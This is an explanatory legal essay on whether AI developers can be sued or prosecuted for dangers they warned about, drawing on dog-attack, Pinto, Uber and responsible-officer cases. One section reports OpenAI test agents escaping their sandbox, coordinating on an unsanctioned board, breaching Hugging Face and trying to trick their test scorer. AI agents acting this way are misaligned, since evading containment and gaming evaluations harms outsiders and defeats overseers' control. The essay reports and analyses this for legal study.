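# Holding AI developers accountable for dangers they knew about: lawsuits, prosecution and tribunals after a disaster

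## What does it mean to hold a developer accountable for a known danger?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them warn publicly that such models could cause a catastrophe, and keep building them. Whether the law can do anything about that is an open question. By late November 2026, no known judgment had found an AI developer criminally liable for a catastrophe, so most of the discussion relies on analogies, ranging from dangerous cars and animals to the trials of industrialists who supplied wartime governments.

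A developer is accountable for a danger, as the term is used here, if someone with legal power can make the company, or the people in it, face consequences for creating that danger. Apologies and voluntary promises to do better do not count. The kind of proceeding determines what the consequences can be and how much someone has to prove to obtain them.

### Suing, fining and prosecuting

A civil claim is mainly meant to compensate for a loss. The person or firm that suffered the loss sues, and in the United States usually has to show only that its version of the facts is more likely than not to be true. If it wins, the court awards damages or issues an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A defendant who loses does not go to prison, and an insurer often pays the damages.

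Regulatory penalties enforce a rule. An agency or a state attorney general (a US state's chief legal officer) seeks them, generally on the same more-likely-than-not standard. The agency or attorney general may not need to show that anyone was hurt, because breaking the rule can be enough. The usual results are fines, compulsory changes to how the business runs, or the loss of a licence.

The state uses criminal prosecution to condemn and punish. The prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and for most crimes must prove a guilty state of mind (mens rea) as well as a wrongful act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that prosecutors carry this extra burden because the penalties include loss of liberty, so society mostly reserves them for people who acted deliberately.

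One event can lead to all of these. A driver who runs down a pedestrian may lose his licence, pay the family and go to prison. If the jury acquits him, the family can still win its own suit, because it has less to prove.

### The company and the people in it

A company can itself be sued or prosecuted. Under the US rule of respondeat superior, it is liable for what its employees do within their jobs and for its benefit, and federal courts apply the rule in criminal cases too. A company cannot go to prison, but a convicted company pays financial penalties, accepts supervision, and may lose government contracts. Its shareholders bear much of the cost.

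To convict an executive or an engineer, a prosecutor normally has to show that person's own actions and state of mind. Seniority alone is rarely enough. Just Security describes two cases in which prosecutors charged different kinds of defendant. Indiana prosecutors charged the Ford Motor Company with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and a jury acquitted it. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

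Knowledge in large organisations is also spread across many people. One employee sees a fault, another reads a complaint, and a manager approves the release without having heard of either. American courts disagree over whether a prosecutor may combine what several employees each knew and treat the company as knowing all of it. Prosecutors cannot combine knowledge this way against an individual defendant.

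### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. Suppose a man's large dog bites a neighbour.

If a man sets a dog on a woman because he wants her hurt, he acts with purpose. If he has nothing against her but lets the dog loose for a run in a locked yard where she is standing, aware that it will almost certainly attack her, he acts with knowledge. When criminal lawyers speak of knowledge of a result in this strict sense, they mean awareness that the harm is practically certain to follow.

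Recklessness requires less certainty. A dog's owner is reckless if he knows it has snapped at people and a trainer has told him to muzzle it, but he takes it through a crowded lobby unmuzzled, hoping it won't bite anyone. He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. With negligence, the risk never occurs to him. He doesn't check his gate latch, which is loose, though any careful owner would have. Strict liability requires no fault at all. In many US states, including California, he has to pay for a bite even if the latch was sound and the dog had never growled.

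Most claims for accidental injury require at least negligence. Most serious crimes require at least recklessness, though severe enough negligence can support a manslaughter charge.

A real dog case shows how much can depend on the level of awareness the law requires. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a California apartment building. People had warned her about the dogs repeatedly, there had been about thirty incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. She still walked them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour in the hallway. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that count, reasoning that murder required her to have known of a high probability of death. An appeal court thought that conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury was enough. According to Just Security, the California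 Supreme Court settled on awareness of "conduct that endangers the life of another". So in California a person who wishes nobody harm, and who is far from certain that any will come, can face a murder charge. The ruling interprets only California's penal code, and other places set different thresholds.

In many criminal statutes, "knowingly" means only that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Knoller knew she was walking unmuzzled dogs, but that does not mean she knew they would kill. Defendants who deliberately avoid learning facts that would make their conduct unlawful cannot always escape liability, because prosecutors can rely on the doctrine of wilful blindness.

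### Wanting harm, risking it and overlooking it

The charge that a developer "knowingly endangers the public" can therefore mean several things, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. One is that the developer wants the harm. Hardly anyone believes this of the frontier companies, and if it were true, the legal case would be simple.

Holding a developer accountable for a known danger may mean accusing it of pursuing something else, such as a medical breakthrough, a profit or a lead over its rivals, while aware that the attempt could end in disaster. Public warnings seem to support this accusation. It amounts to knowledge only if the developer thinks disaster is practically certain. Otherwise the charge is recklessness, which depends largely on whether the risk was "unjustifiable". A surgeon who operates with a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient is not reckless if the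 patient would probably die without the operation. Developers can similarly argue that the benefits they expect justify the risk. The comparison is weakest on consent, because most of the people an AI disaster would hurt never agreed to the risk, whereas the surgeon's patient did and stands to gain from it.

A developer may instead be accused of negligence for failing to notice a danger that a careful company would have seen. Negligence can support a large civil judgment but usually falls short of a serious crime.

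### Causation

Fault must also be linked to the harm. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. It then asks whether the link is close enough for blame, which depends largely on whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable and whether someone else's free choice intervened. If the dog's owner leaves the gate open and a stranger goads the animal into biting, the owner can argue that the stranger is to blame.

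AI complicates the second question because the developer's decision leads to damage through software whose particular steps nobody chose. Just Security says this blurs the line between tool and independent actor, and that the models' unpredictability arguably protects their makers from charges that require knowledge or wilfulness. But Knoller did not choose the moment of the attack either, and a defendant who could foresee the kind of harm can seldom escape liability by pointing out that its exact path was a surprise. A developer's position is stronger when a user deliberately uses the model to commit a crime, because another person's decision then comes between the developer's decision and the harm.

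### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The closest thing to an example is a break-in that physically hurt nobody. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task through many steps without a person approving each one.

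OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It intended the agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. They bypassed both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. The company called it a "warning shot", a term for an AI disaster or near miss serious enough to change policy but small enough to survive.

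OpenAI invited in researchers from METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part, on 21 July, it said that the models had been after the solutions to their test. The outside researchers concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it into passing tasks that in many cases were impossible. In neither account did a human order the attack. Some agents' reasoning logs include the observation that Hugging Face was outside the assigned task, but a model's log is not a record of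 an employee's state of mind, and mens rea (a guilty state of mind) has so far applied only to humans.

The damage was real but fairly contained. OpenAI reported in its technical account that agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, reports that it had found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents also used four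 accounts on other outside services and broke into OpenAI's infrastructure, though OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee said it "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That may matter when a court measures the loss, but it does little to show whether OpenAI took enough care.

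The dates of the warnings help show what OpenAI knew before its agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the test need not stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In early July OpenAI resumed testing after a security incident in the same research environment and repairs. It did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until about a week after it happened (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, and said that the leaders handling the July incident had not understood what the message board meant.

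Nothing in this record suggests purpose, or knowledge in the strict sense. The dispute is between recklessness and negligence (or no legal fault at all), and it depends on whether anyone who could have stopped the tests understood that outsiders were at risk. In the lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" models without adequate safeguards, meaning that it was aware of a danger. He calls the attack itself "foreseeable", a term from negligence law.

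The public evidence on what staff understood comes largely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and studied the agents' conduct, but their remit did not include checking the company's own report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Investigators with legal powers can go further, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August.

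### The routes that people propose

For dangers like this one, and for far larger ones, the proposals are these:

- Victims could sue for their losses, or governments could sue on the public's behalf, as California did in November 2026 with allegations that no court has yet tested.
- Regulators could investigate and impose penalties before anyone has suffered a serious loss.
- Prosecutors could use existing criminal law. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI faced no charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute.
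- Legislatures could create new crimes that cover reckless AI development itself.
- The International Criminal Court could try individuals, if their conduct fits one of the crimes in its founding treaty, the Rome Statute.
- States could set up a special international tribunal after an AI disaster.

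## Do developers' own warnings prove that they knew the danger?

Most of those legal routes are easier to pursue if the developer understood the danger beforehand. Prosecutors and plaintiffs usually have to reconstruct what a defendant knew from emails and reluctant witnesses, but AI executives and senior researchers have described the danger in public, and some have estimated its probability. Their statements are good evidence that they took the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, but don't prove knowledge in the strict criminal sense. They support a charge of recklessness only if an accuser can connect them to a particular danger and a particular decision.

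### What people at the companies have said

In 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, signed it too. Friedman (2025) writes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that Amodei puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe between 10% and 25%. The range comes from a 2023 interview, where Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included misuse and conflict between states as well as runaway models, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

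Amodei has since become more specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he criticised people who had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, but he also wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (reported by SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. That month he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That warning would be more useful to a prosecutor than the percentage, because it describes a kind of harm, a mechanism and a period.

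Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had spent three years at the two companies combined, including four months at Anthropic, although the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts all three years at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports both this statement and his time at each company). His account is better evidence of what colleagues feared than of any particular lapse.

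Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

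Also on 9 September, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

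Christiano's risk estimates differ by date and by event. In September he put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. In November, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported a higher figure for the coming year. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted him giving "maybe 20 percent" to a broader event, in which AI disrupts ordinary life within a year by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage. The same article said a coin toss might be humanity's best odds over the next year or so. In the transcript, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the coin flip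 has no one-year limit and applies only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and Christiano says he hopes the real probability is much lower. He also told the audience that any number is somebody's "subjective opinion".

Anthropic has warned of AI's dangers as a company, in the documents it prepared for selling shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) described a draft as disclosing that the technology "poses" risks to humanity's existence. The public filing, as quoted by Boston 25 News, says advanced AI poses such risks if companies develop and operate it without enough safeguards. Other passages are more damaging because they concern Anthropic's own controls. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate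 or that it will spot the capabilities it ought to restrict. In the draft, it also conceded that models may notice when it is testing them, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*).

### Whose words, and when

Under US federal evidence rules, a prosecutor may normally use a company's own statements against it, as well as statements employees made about their work while they still worked there. Anthropic's filing clearly qualifies, and Hubinger's post probably does. Coxon's is harder to use because he was announcing that he had left. Christiano speaks only for himself and, as Raj notes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, has no vote on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. If the defendant is an individual executive, a colleague's fears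 show nothing about the executive's state of mind unless the prosecutor can prove that the executive shared them or at least heard them.

The date of a warning also matters, because the accused must have been aware of the risk when he acted. Christiano wrote two months after the Hugging Face break-in, about what he "now" believed, so his statement is very weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders understood in July. It would be much stronger evidence in a case about something OpenAI did in 2027, because by then the directors would have had a written warning from one of their own.

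### From a 10% risk to recklessness

Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. Knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, and even a 50% estimate would fall well short of that.

Recklessness has no such threshold. The usual American definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on. It requires conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The prosecutor has to prove every part.

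The warnings are most useful for proving conscious awareness of the danger. An executive who has published a percentage for the risk can hardly claim that he never considered it, though he can claim that he didn't mean it. Fortune noted that sceptics see talk of extinction as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, and Wilkins asks why anyone who believed it wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Coxon insists that this is no "marketing stunt". Developers would find it awkward to argue that the warnings were hype, because investors and customers heard them too. Carrying on with the work doesn't prove disbelief either, just as many people who drive drunk know that drunk driving kills.

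No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial. Under the Model Penal Code, the jury considers the "nature and degree" of the risk, so it can weigh how bad the harm would be as well as how likely. The following invented figures show why that matters.

Suppose a company's own safety team estimates that a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. On average, going ahead would kill 1,000 people (a million divided by a thousand). Three more months of testing would cost $2 billion and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, lowering the average toll to 100. The testing would therefore save 900 lives on average, at about $2.2 million each. US agencies weighing safety rules value preventing one death at more than $10 million. On these numbers, skipping the tests looks unjustifiable, even though the accident was very unlikely.

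The company could reply that delay also harms people. If a three-month delay led to 2,000 deaths that the model's medical discoveries would have prevented, the benefit of skipping the tests would outweigh the risk. But the company can count only the benefits lost because of the delay, not every benefit of AI. A jury would not have to do this calculation, and some jurors would be reluctant to call a 1-in-1,000 chance substantial. Still, the calculation shows that a low probability is not a defence by itself.

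A prosecutor must still prove the gross deviation. A developer will say that it did what every other frontier company does. Common practice helps a defendant, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of the trade did the same. Christiano's view that the whole industry falls short would help a prosecutor, as would his reaction in November to the companies' work on better algorithms, which Constantin quotes: "I think they should stop that right now". Even so, a gross deviation is hard to prove. In the Pinto case, prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew of one specific design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted.

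### Marjorie Knoller's dogs

*People v. Knoller* had the opposite outcome. In January 2001 Knoller's two Presa Canarios killed Diane Whipple, a neighbour in her San Francisco apartment building. According to Just Security, people had told Knoller that the dogs had killed livestock and attacked other animals, and that they would be a liability in any household. Neighbours and professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had already bitten one neighbour, lunged at a pregnant woman and attacked other people's pets.

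Murder in California requires malice. Courts will find implied malice when someone deliberately does something dangerous to life, knowing the danger and going ahead anyway. The California Supreme Court confirmed that standard in 2007 and sent the case back, and a trial judge reinstated the murder conviction in 2008.

Knoller's case resembles that of AI developers. She did not want anyone to die and probably expected each walk to end without a death, but she had heard the warnings. An AI executive who says publicly that his industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone has partly admitted that he is aware of the risk.

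But a developer who warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity has admitted to knowing of a much more general danger than Knoller did, since she knew about two particular dogs. He is more like a breeder who says that big dogs kill people every year and goes on breeding them. If one of his models later helps to black out a city's hospitals, his lawyers will say that he never had that model or that kind of failure in mind.

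The closest match for Knoller's thirty incidents is a company's record of what its own models have done. Since July 2026 OpenAI has known that its agents can get out of a test and break into another company's servers. If agents escaped the same way again and somebody died, the case would look far more like Knoller's than a case based on general warnings about extinction would. Anthropic's public filing contains a similarly specific warning, that models might gain access to third-party systems against a user's intent (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

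The available precautions also differ. Knoller could have bought a muzzle, but by Hubinger's account Anthropic does not yet have a comparable safeguard for superintelligence. A defence lawyer would argue that nobody can disregard a precaution that doesn't exist. The prosecutor would answer that the developer could have held the system back, as an owner can leave a dog at home if no muzzle fits it.

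### The developers' answer

Developers deny that they disregard the risk. They publish warnings about it, pay for research to reduce it, and ask governments to step in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. The following month, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI, and that this is the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

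Some of this is less persuasive than it first appears. A person who reads Anthropic's filing can choose not to buy the shares but is still exposed to the risk. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. A jury could consider that a lot or a little. Asking for regulation shows good faith, but it also confirms that the developer knew of the danger. Florida's attorney general has already quoted such requests against OpenAI in court, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reported.

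The claim that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer is harder to dismiss. Hubinger's 10% covers AI as a whole, whereas recklessness concerns the risk that the defendant's own conduct creates. Suppose the overall risk is 10% and would fall to 9.9% if one company shut down. That company adds a tenth of a percentage point, which is still eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. But if its customers and researchers would move to less careful firms and raise the risk to 11%, the company lowers the risk by staying open. Christiano gives a reason of this sort for joining OpenAI's board. Coxon attributes the belief to Anthropic too, and calls acting on it a "hubristic gamble".

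Nobody can measure which of those figures is closer to the truth. Even if a company sincerely believed the risk was justified, the jury would decide whether it was. Jurors would probably look at things they could check, such as whether the company took more care than its rivals and accepted delays when its own tests went badly. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, which would be awkward for the company to explain. Wartime industrialists tried the blunter argument that a rival would have done the same thing anyway.

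### Would this teach companies to keep quiet?

If a published percentage estimate of the risk can help convict its author, lawyers will tell developers to stop publishing such estimates. Public debate would suffer, and outsiders would learn less about the dangers, since they rely largely on people inside the companies. Safety teams afraid to write down their doubts would catch fewer problems. A test based on awareness could also be harder on a company that had thought more about the danger. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood" (Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*). If he is right, the test would be harder on Anthropic.

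There is little evidence so far that fear of liability is silencing anyone. In Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon says that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, but he says they do this because they want "to sound sensible". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Lawyers may have influenced that wording, or Anthropic may have wanted to look like a normal business to investors. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Pachocki and Christiano still spoke out in September, though a civil suit is a milder threat than prison.

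Staying silent about a danger also carries legal risks. A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the material risks it knows of. The State of AI, a commentary site, observed that Anthropic had faced few consequences for talking about existential risk until it had to put its views in a document that its officers and directors sign. Executives who left out a danger they had discussed among themselves would risk a fraud claim. Prosecutors can also subpoena internal messages, even if the company says nothing in public.

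A company could go further and avoid finding out, for instance by cancelling a test whose result might be embarrassing. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers part of this. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court said the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who strongly suspects that a model can already escape its test environment, and cancels the check for that reason, meets both requirements. An executive who thinks the chance is 10% does not, and neither does one who never hired anybody to look. Negligence suits both of those cases better, because it depends on what a careful company would have found out rather than on what the defendant knew.

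Legislators could also protect some candour directly. Under US evidence rules, plaintiffs generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove the owner was negligent, partly so that owners won't be afraid to make them. A similar rule could keep general forecasts of catastrophe out of a trial while still allowing test results, incident reports and internal alarms. It would sometimes shield a company that accurately predicted a disaster and did nothing. Otherwise prosecutors would lose little, because a forecast about AI in general is poor evidence of fault in a particular accident. An alarm like the one OpenAI's staff received on 27 June, together with the record of what they decided to do about it, is much better evidence.

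## What could prosecutors charge under existing criminal law?

A prosecutor who has evidence of an internal warning still needs an offence that fits it. The main candidates are manslaughter, murder, reckless endangerment and computer intrusion, all of which legislators and judges developed with human offenders in mind. These offences suit an AI accident that kills someone better than they suit a computer break-in by an AI agent.

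### An act without a guilty mind

Normally the same person must both commit the wrongful act and have a guilty mind. When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, the engineers and executives didn't commit the act, and the software that did has no mind that criminal law recognises. Just Security describes a potential "accountability gap", with real victims and "no obvious person to punish".

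Older law closes part of the gap. A thief who sends a six-year-old through a window to fetch a purse is guilty of stealing it, even though the child is too young to commit a crime. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. US federal law similarly covers anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. So an engineer who told an AI agent to rob a bank's accounts would be as guilty as if he had typed every command. But the rule applies only if he intended the robbery, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agents did in 2026.

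If nobody intended the harm, the possible charges depend heavily on how each offence is defined. Manslaughter requires a death, which many kinds of reckless human act can cause. A manager's decision to keep a test running could be such an act, even if the AI agent's behaviour came between that decision and the death. Computer intrusion requires a particular act, getting into a system without permission, and usually somebody has to do it on purpose.

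### Manslaughter and murder

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a security test, gets into a hospital's network and disables the hospital's infusion pumps, and a patient dies. A manager saw signs of trouble that morning but let the test continue.

In many American states, a prosecutor can prove manslaughter by showing that the defendant recklessly caused a death. Many also have a lesser crime of negligent homicide, which covers a defendant who never noticed the risk, if missing it was a gross departure from ordinary care. In England, gross negligence manslaughter requires proof that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death. A reasonable person in the defendant's position must also have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death, and the jury must consider the breach bad enough to be criminal.

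The prosecutor would probably struggle most to prove foreseeability. If the morning's signs suggested only that agents were copying files from a software company, the manager could argue he had foreseen a data breach but not a death. He could also blame the hospital for running pumps on a badly protected network, though a victim's poor security seldom excuses the person who caused the harm. His defense would be much weaker if someone had told him the agents were scanning hospitals.

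To prove murder by implied malice in California, prosecutors would have to show that the manager personally knew he was endangering life, which is the weak point of the case. Marjorie Knoller knew this because of her dogs' record. According to Just Security, an AI developer would probably need to have received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm, and to have refused feasible, widely recognised safeguards. A manager who received one ambiguous warning could more realistically be charged with manslaughter than with murder.

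### Reckless endangerment

Now suppose a nurse notices the failed pumps in time and nobody dies. Prosecutors can't charge homicide, but many states have an offence for this kind of near miss. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" another in danger of death or serious injury.

Prosecutors in an AI case would struggle to show physical danger to a person, which reckless endangerment requires. An agent that copies datasets or reads files on a statistics website puts nobody's life at risk, even if its methods are alarming. Arizona's version of the offence requires a substantial risk of *imminent* death or physical injury, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent had only got into a bank's computer systems. California has no general offence of reckless endangerment. Where the offence exists, it is often a misdemeanour,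 so a conviction might bring only a small penalty even if the risk was very large.

### Computer intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers break-ins, but its main provision on stolen information applies only to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Another provision punishes reckless damage, again only if the defendant got in intentionally. Neither covers a person who was merely careless about whether his software would break in.

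That is probably the best answer to Schneier's question about why OpenAI faced no charges under the Act over Hugging Face. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI intended hacking because it was measuring how well its models exploited security flaws, but OpenAI meant them to attack test targets. A locksmith who tells his apprentice to practise on their own shop door likewise hasn't intended a burglary if the apprentice opens the shop next door.

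This defence may fail if staff realise that their agents are inside a stranger's system and leave them running, because a jury could then infer that the company intends the access. A prosecutor would therefore want to know what the people who handled the June alarm and the July incident understood, and when.

### How a person's crime becomes the company's

American courts have applied respondeat superior to crimes since 1909, when the Supreme Court decided *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. The railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The company argued that it could not be criminally liable for an employee's acts, but the Court rejected this argument, reasoning in effect that a company can act only through its employees.

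The rule makes an employer responsible for an employee's crime, so an employee must have committed one. Just Security suggests that courts may come to ask whether an AI agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and to benefit the company. That would be a large departure from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which judges often follow and which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. Even if a court treated the AI agent as an employee, the software would have no guilty mind to attribute to the company. A prosecutor would do better to look for a human employee whose recklessness can be attributed to the company, such as the manager in the hospital example.

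Large companies were traditionally much harder to convict under English law. For crimes that require a guilty mind, the culprit usually had to be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket did not qualify, so a big company could often escape conviction because its directors were far removed from the wrongdoing. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is also guilty if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within his actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it, so a head of research at an AI company could easily count. The 2023 rule did not cover manslaughter or hacking, but a 2025 government bill proposed extending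 it to all crimes.

For deaths, Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 is better suited to the hospital case. A company is guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors don't have to find one guilty individual, so they can use the Act even when knowledge was scattered among many employees. However, only the company can be convicted under the Act, and the main penalty is a fine.

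### Dotterweich, Park and the responsible officer

Two American cases allow an executive to be convicted without proof of a guilty mind. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs, repackaged them under its own label, and shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak. The jury couldn't agree on the company's guilt, but it convicted Dotterweich. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, five to four, because he had a "responsible share" in the shipments.

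John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about the problem, and found more rodents when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but the doctrine can also lead to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella.

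Park was in much the same position as an AI executive who hears that his company's agents have escaped, delegates the repair and then learns that it has happened again. But his conviction depended on the food and drug laws, which make it a crime to ship or store contaminated food regardless of intent. Homicide and hacking laws require proof of the defendant's state of mind, so prosecutors can't simply apply *Park* to them. They would need a statute that makes losing control of an AI agent a crime regardless of intent, as the food and drug laws do for storing food in a rat-infested warehouse. The doctrine is therefore more useful to legislators than to today's prosecutors. It can also be unfair, since an honest executive can get a criminal record for a subordinate's mistake.

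### Ford and Uber

Prosecutors and juries have twice had to consider whether a company was criminally liable for a dangerous machine. One case followed deaths in a Ford Pinto in August 1978, when a van hit the car from behind on an Indiana highway and the fuel tank caught fire. The local prosecutor charged Ford, but none of its executives, with reckless homicide.

Ford's acquittal in 1980 is weaker evidence that such cases are hopeless than lawyers often suggest. Indiana's homicide statute was new, so the court largely confined the case to whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall the June before the crash and said it was working as fast as it could. The judge also excluded many of Ford's internal documents. The jurors never squarely decided whether selling the Pinto with that fuel tank had been a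 crime. An AI developer could benefit from the same timing problem if a legislature passed a tougher law after the crucial decisions, because nobody may be punished for conduct that wasn't a crime when it took place (nullum crimen sine lege). Ford also had little at stake financially, because the maximum fine was $30,000.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor decided not to charge the company. A grand jury indicted the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so the case never went to a jury trial, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

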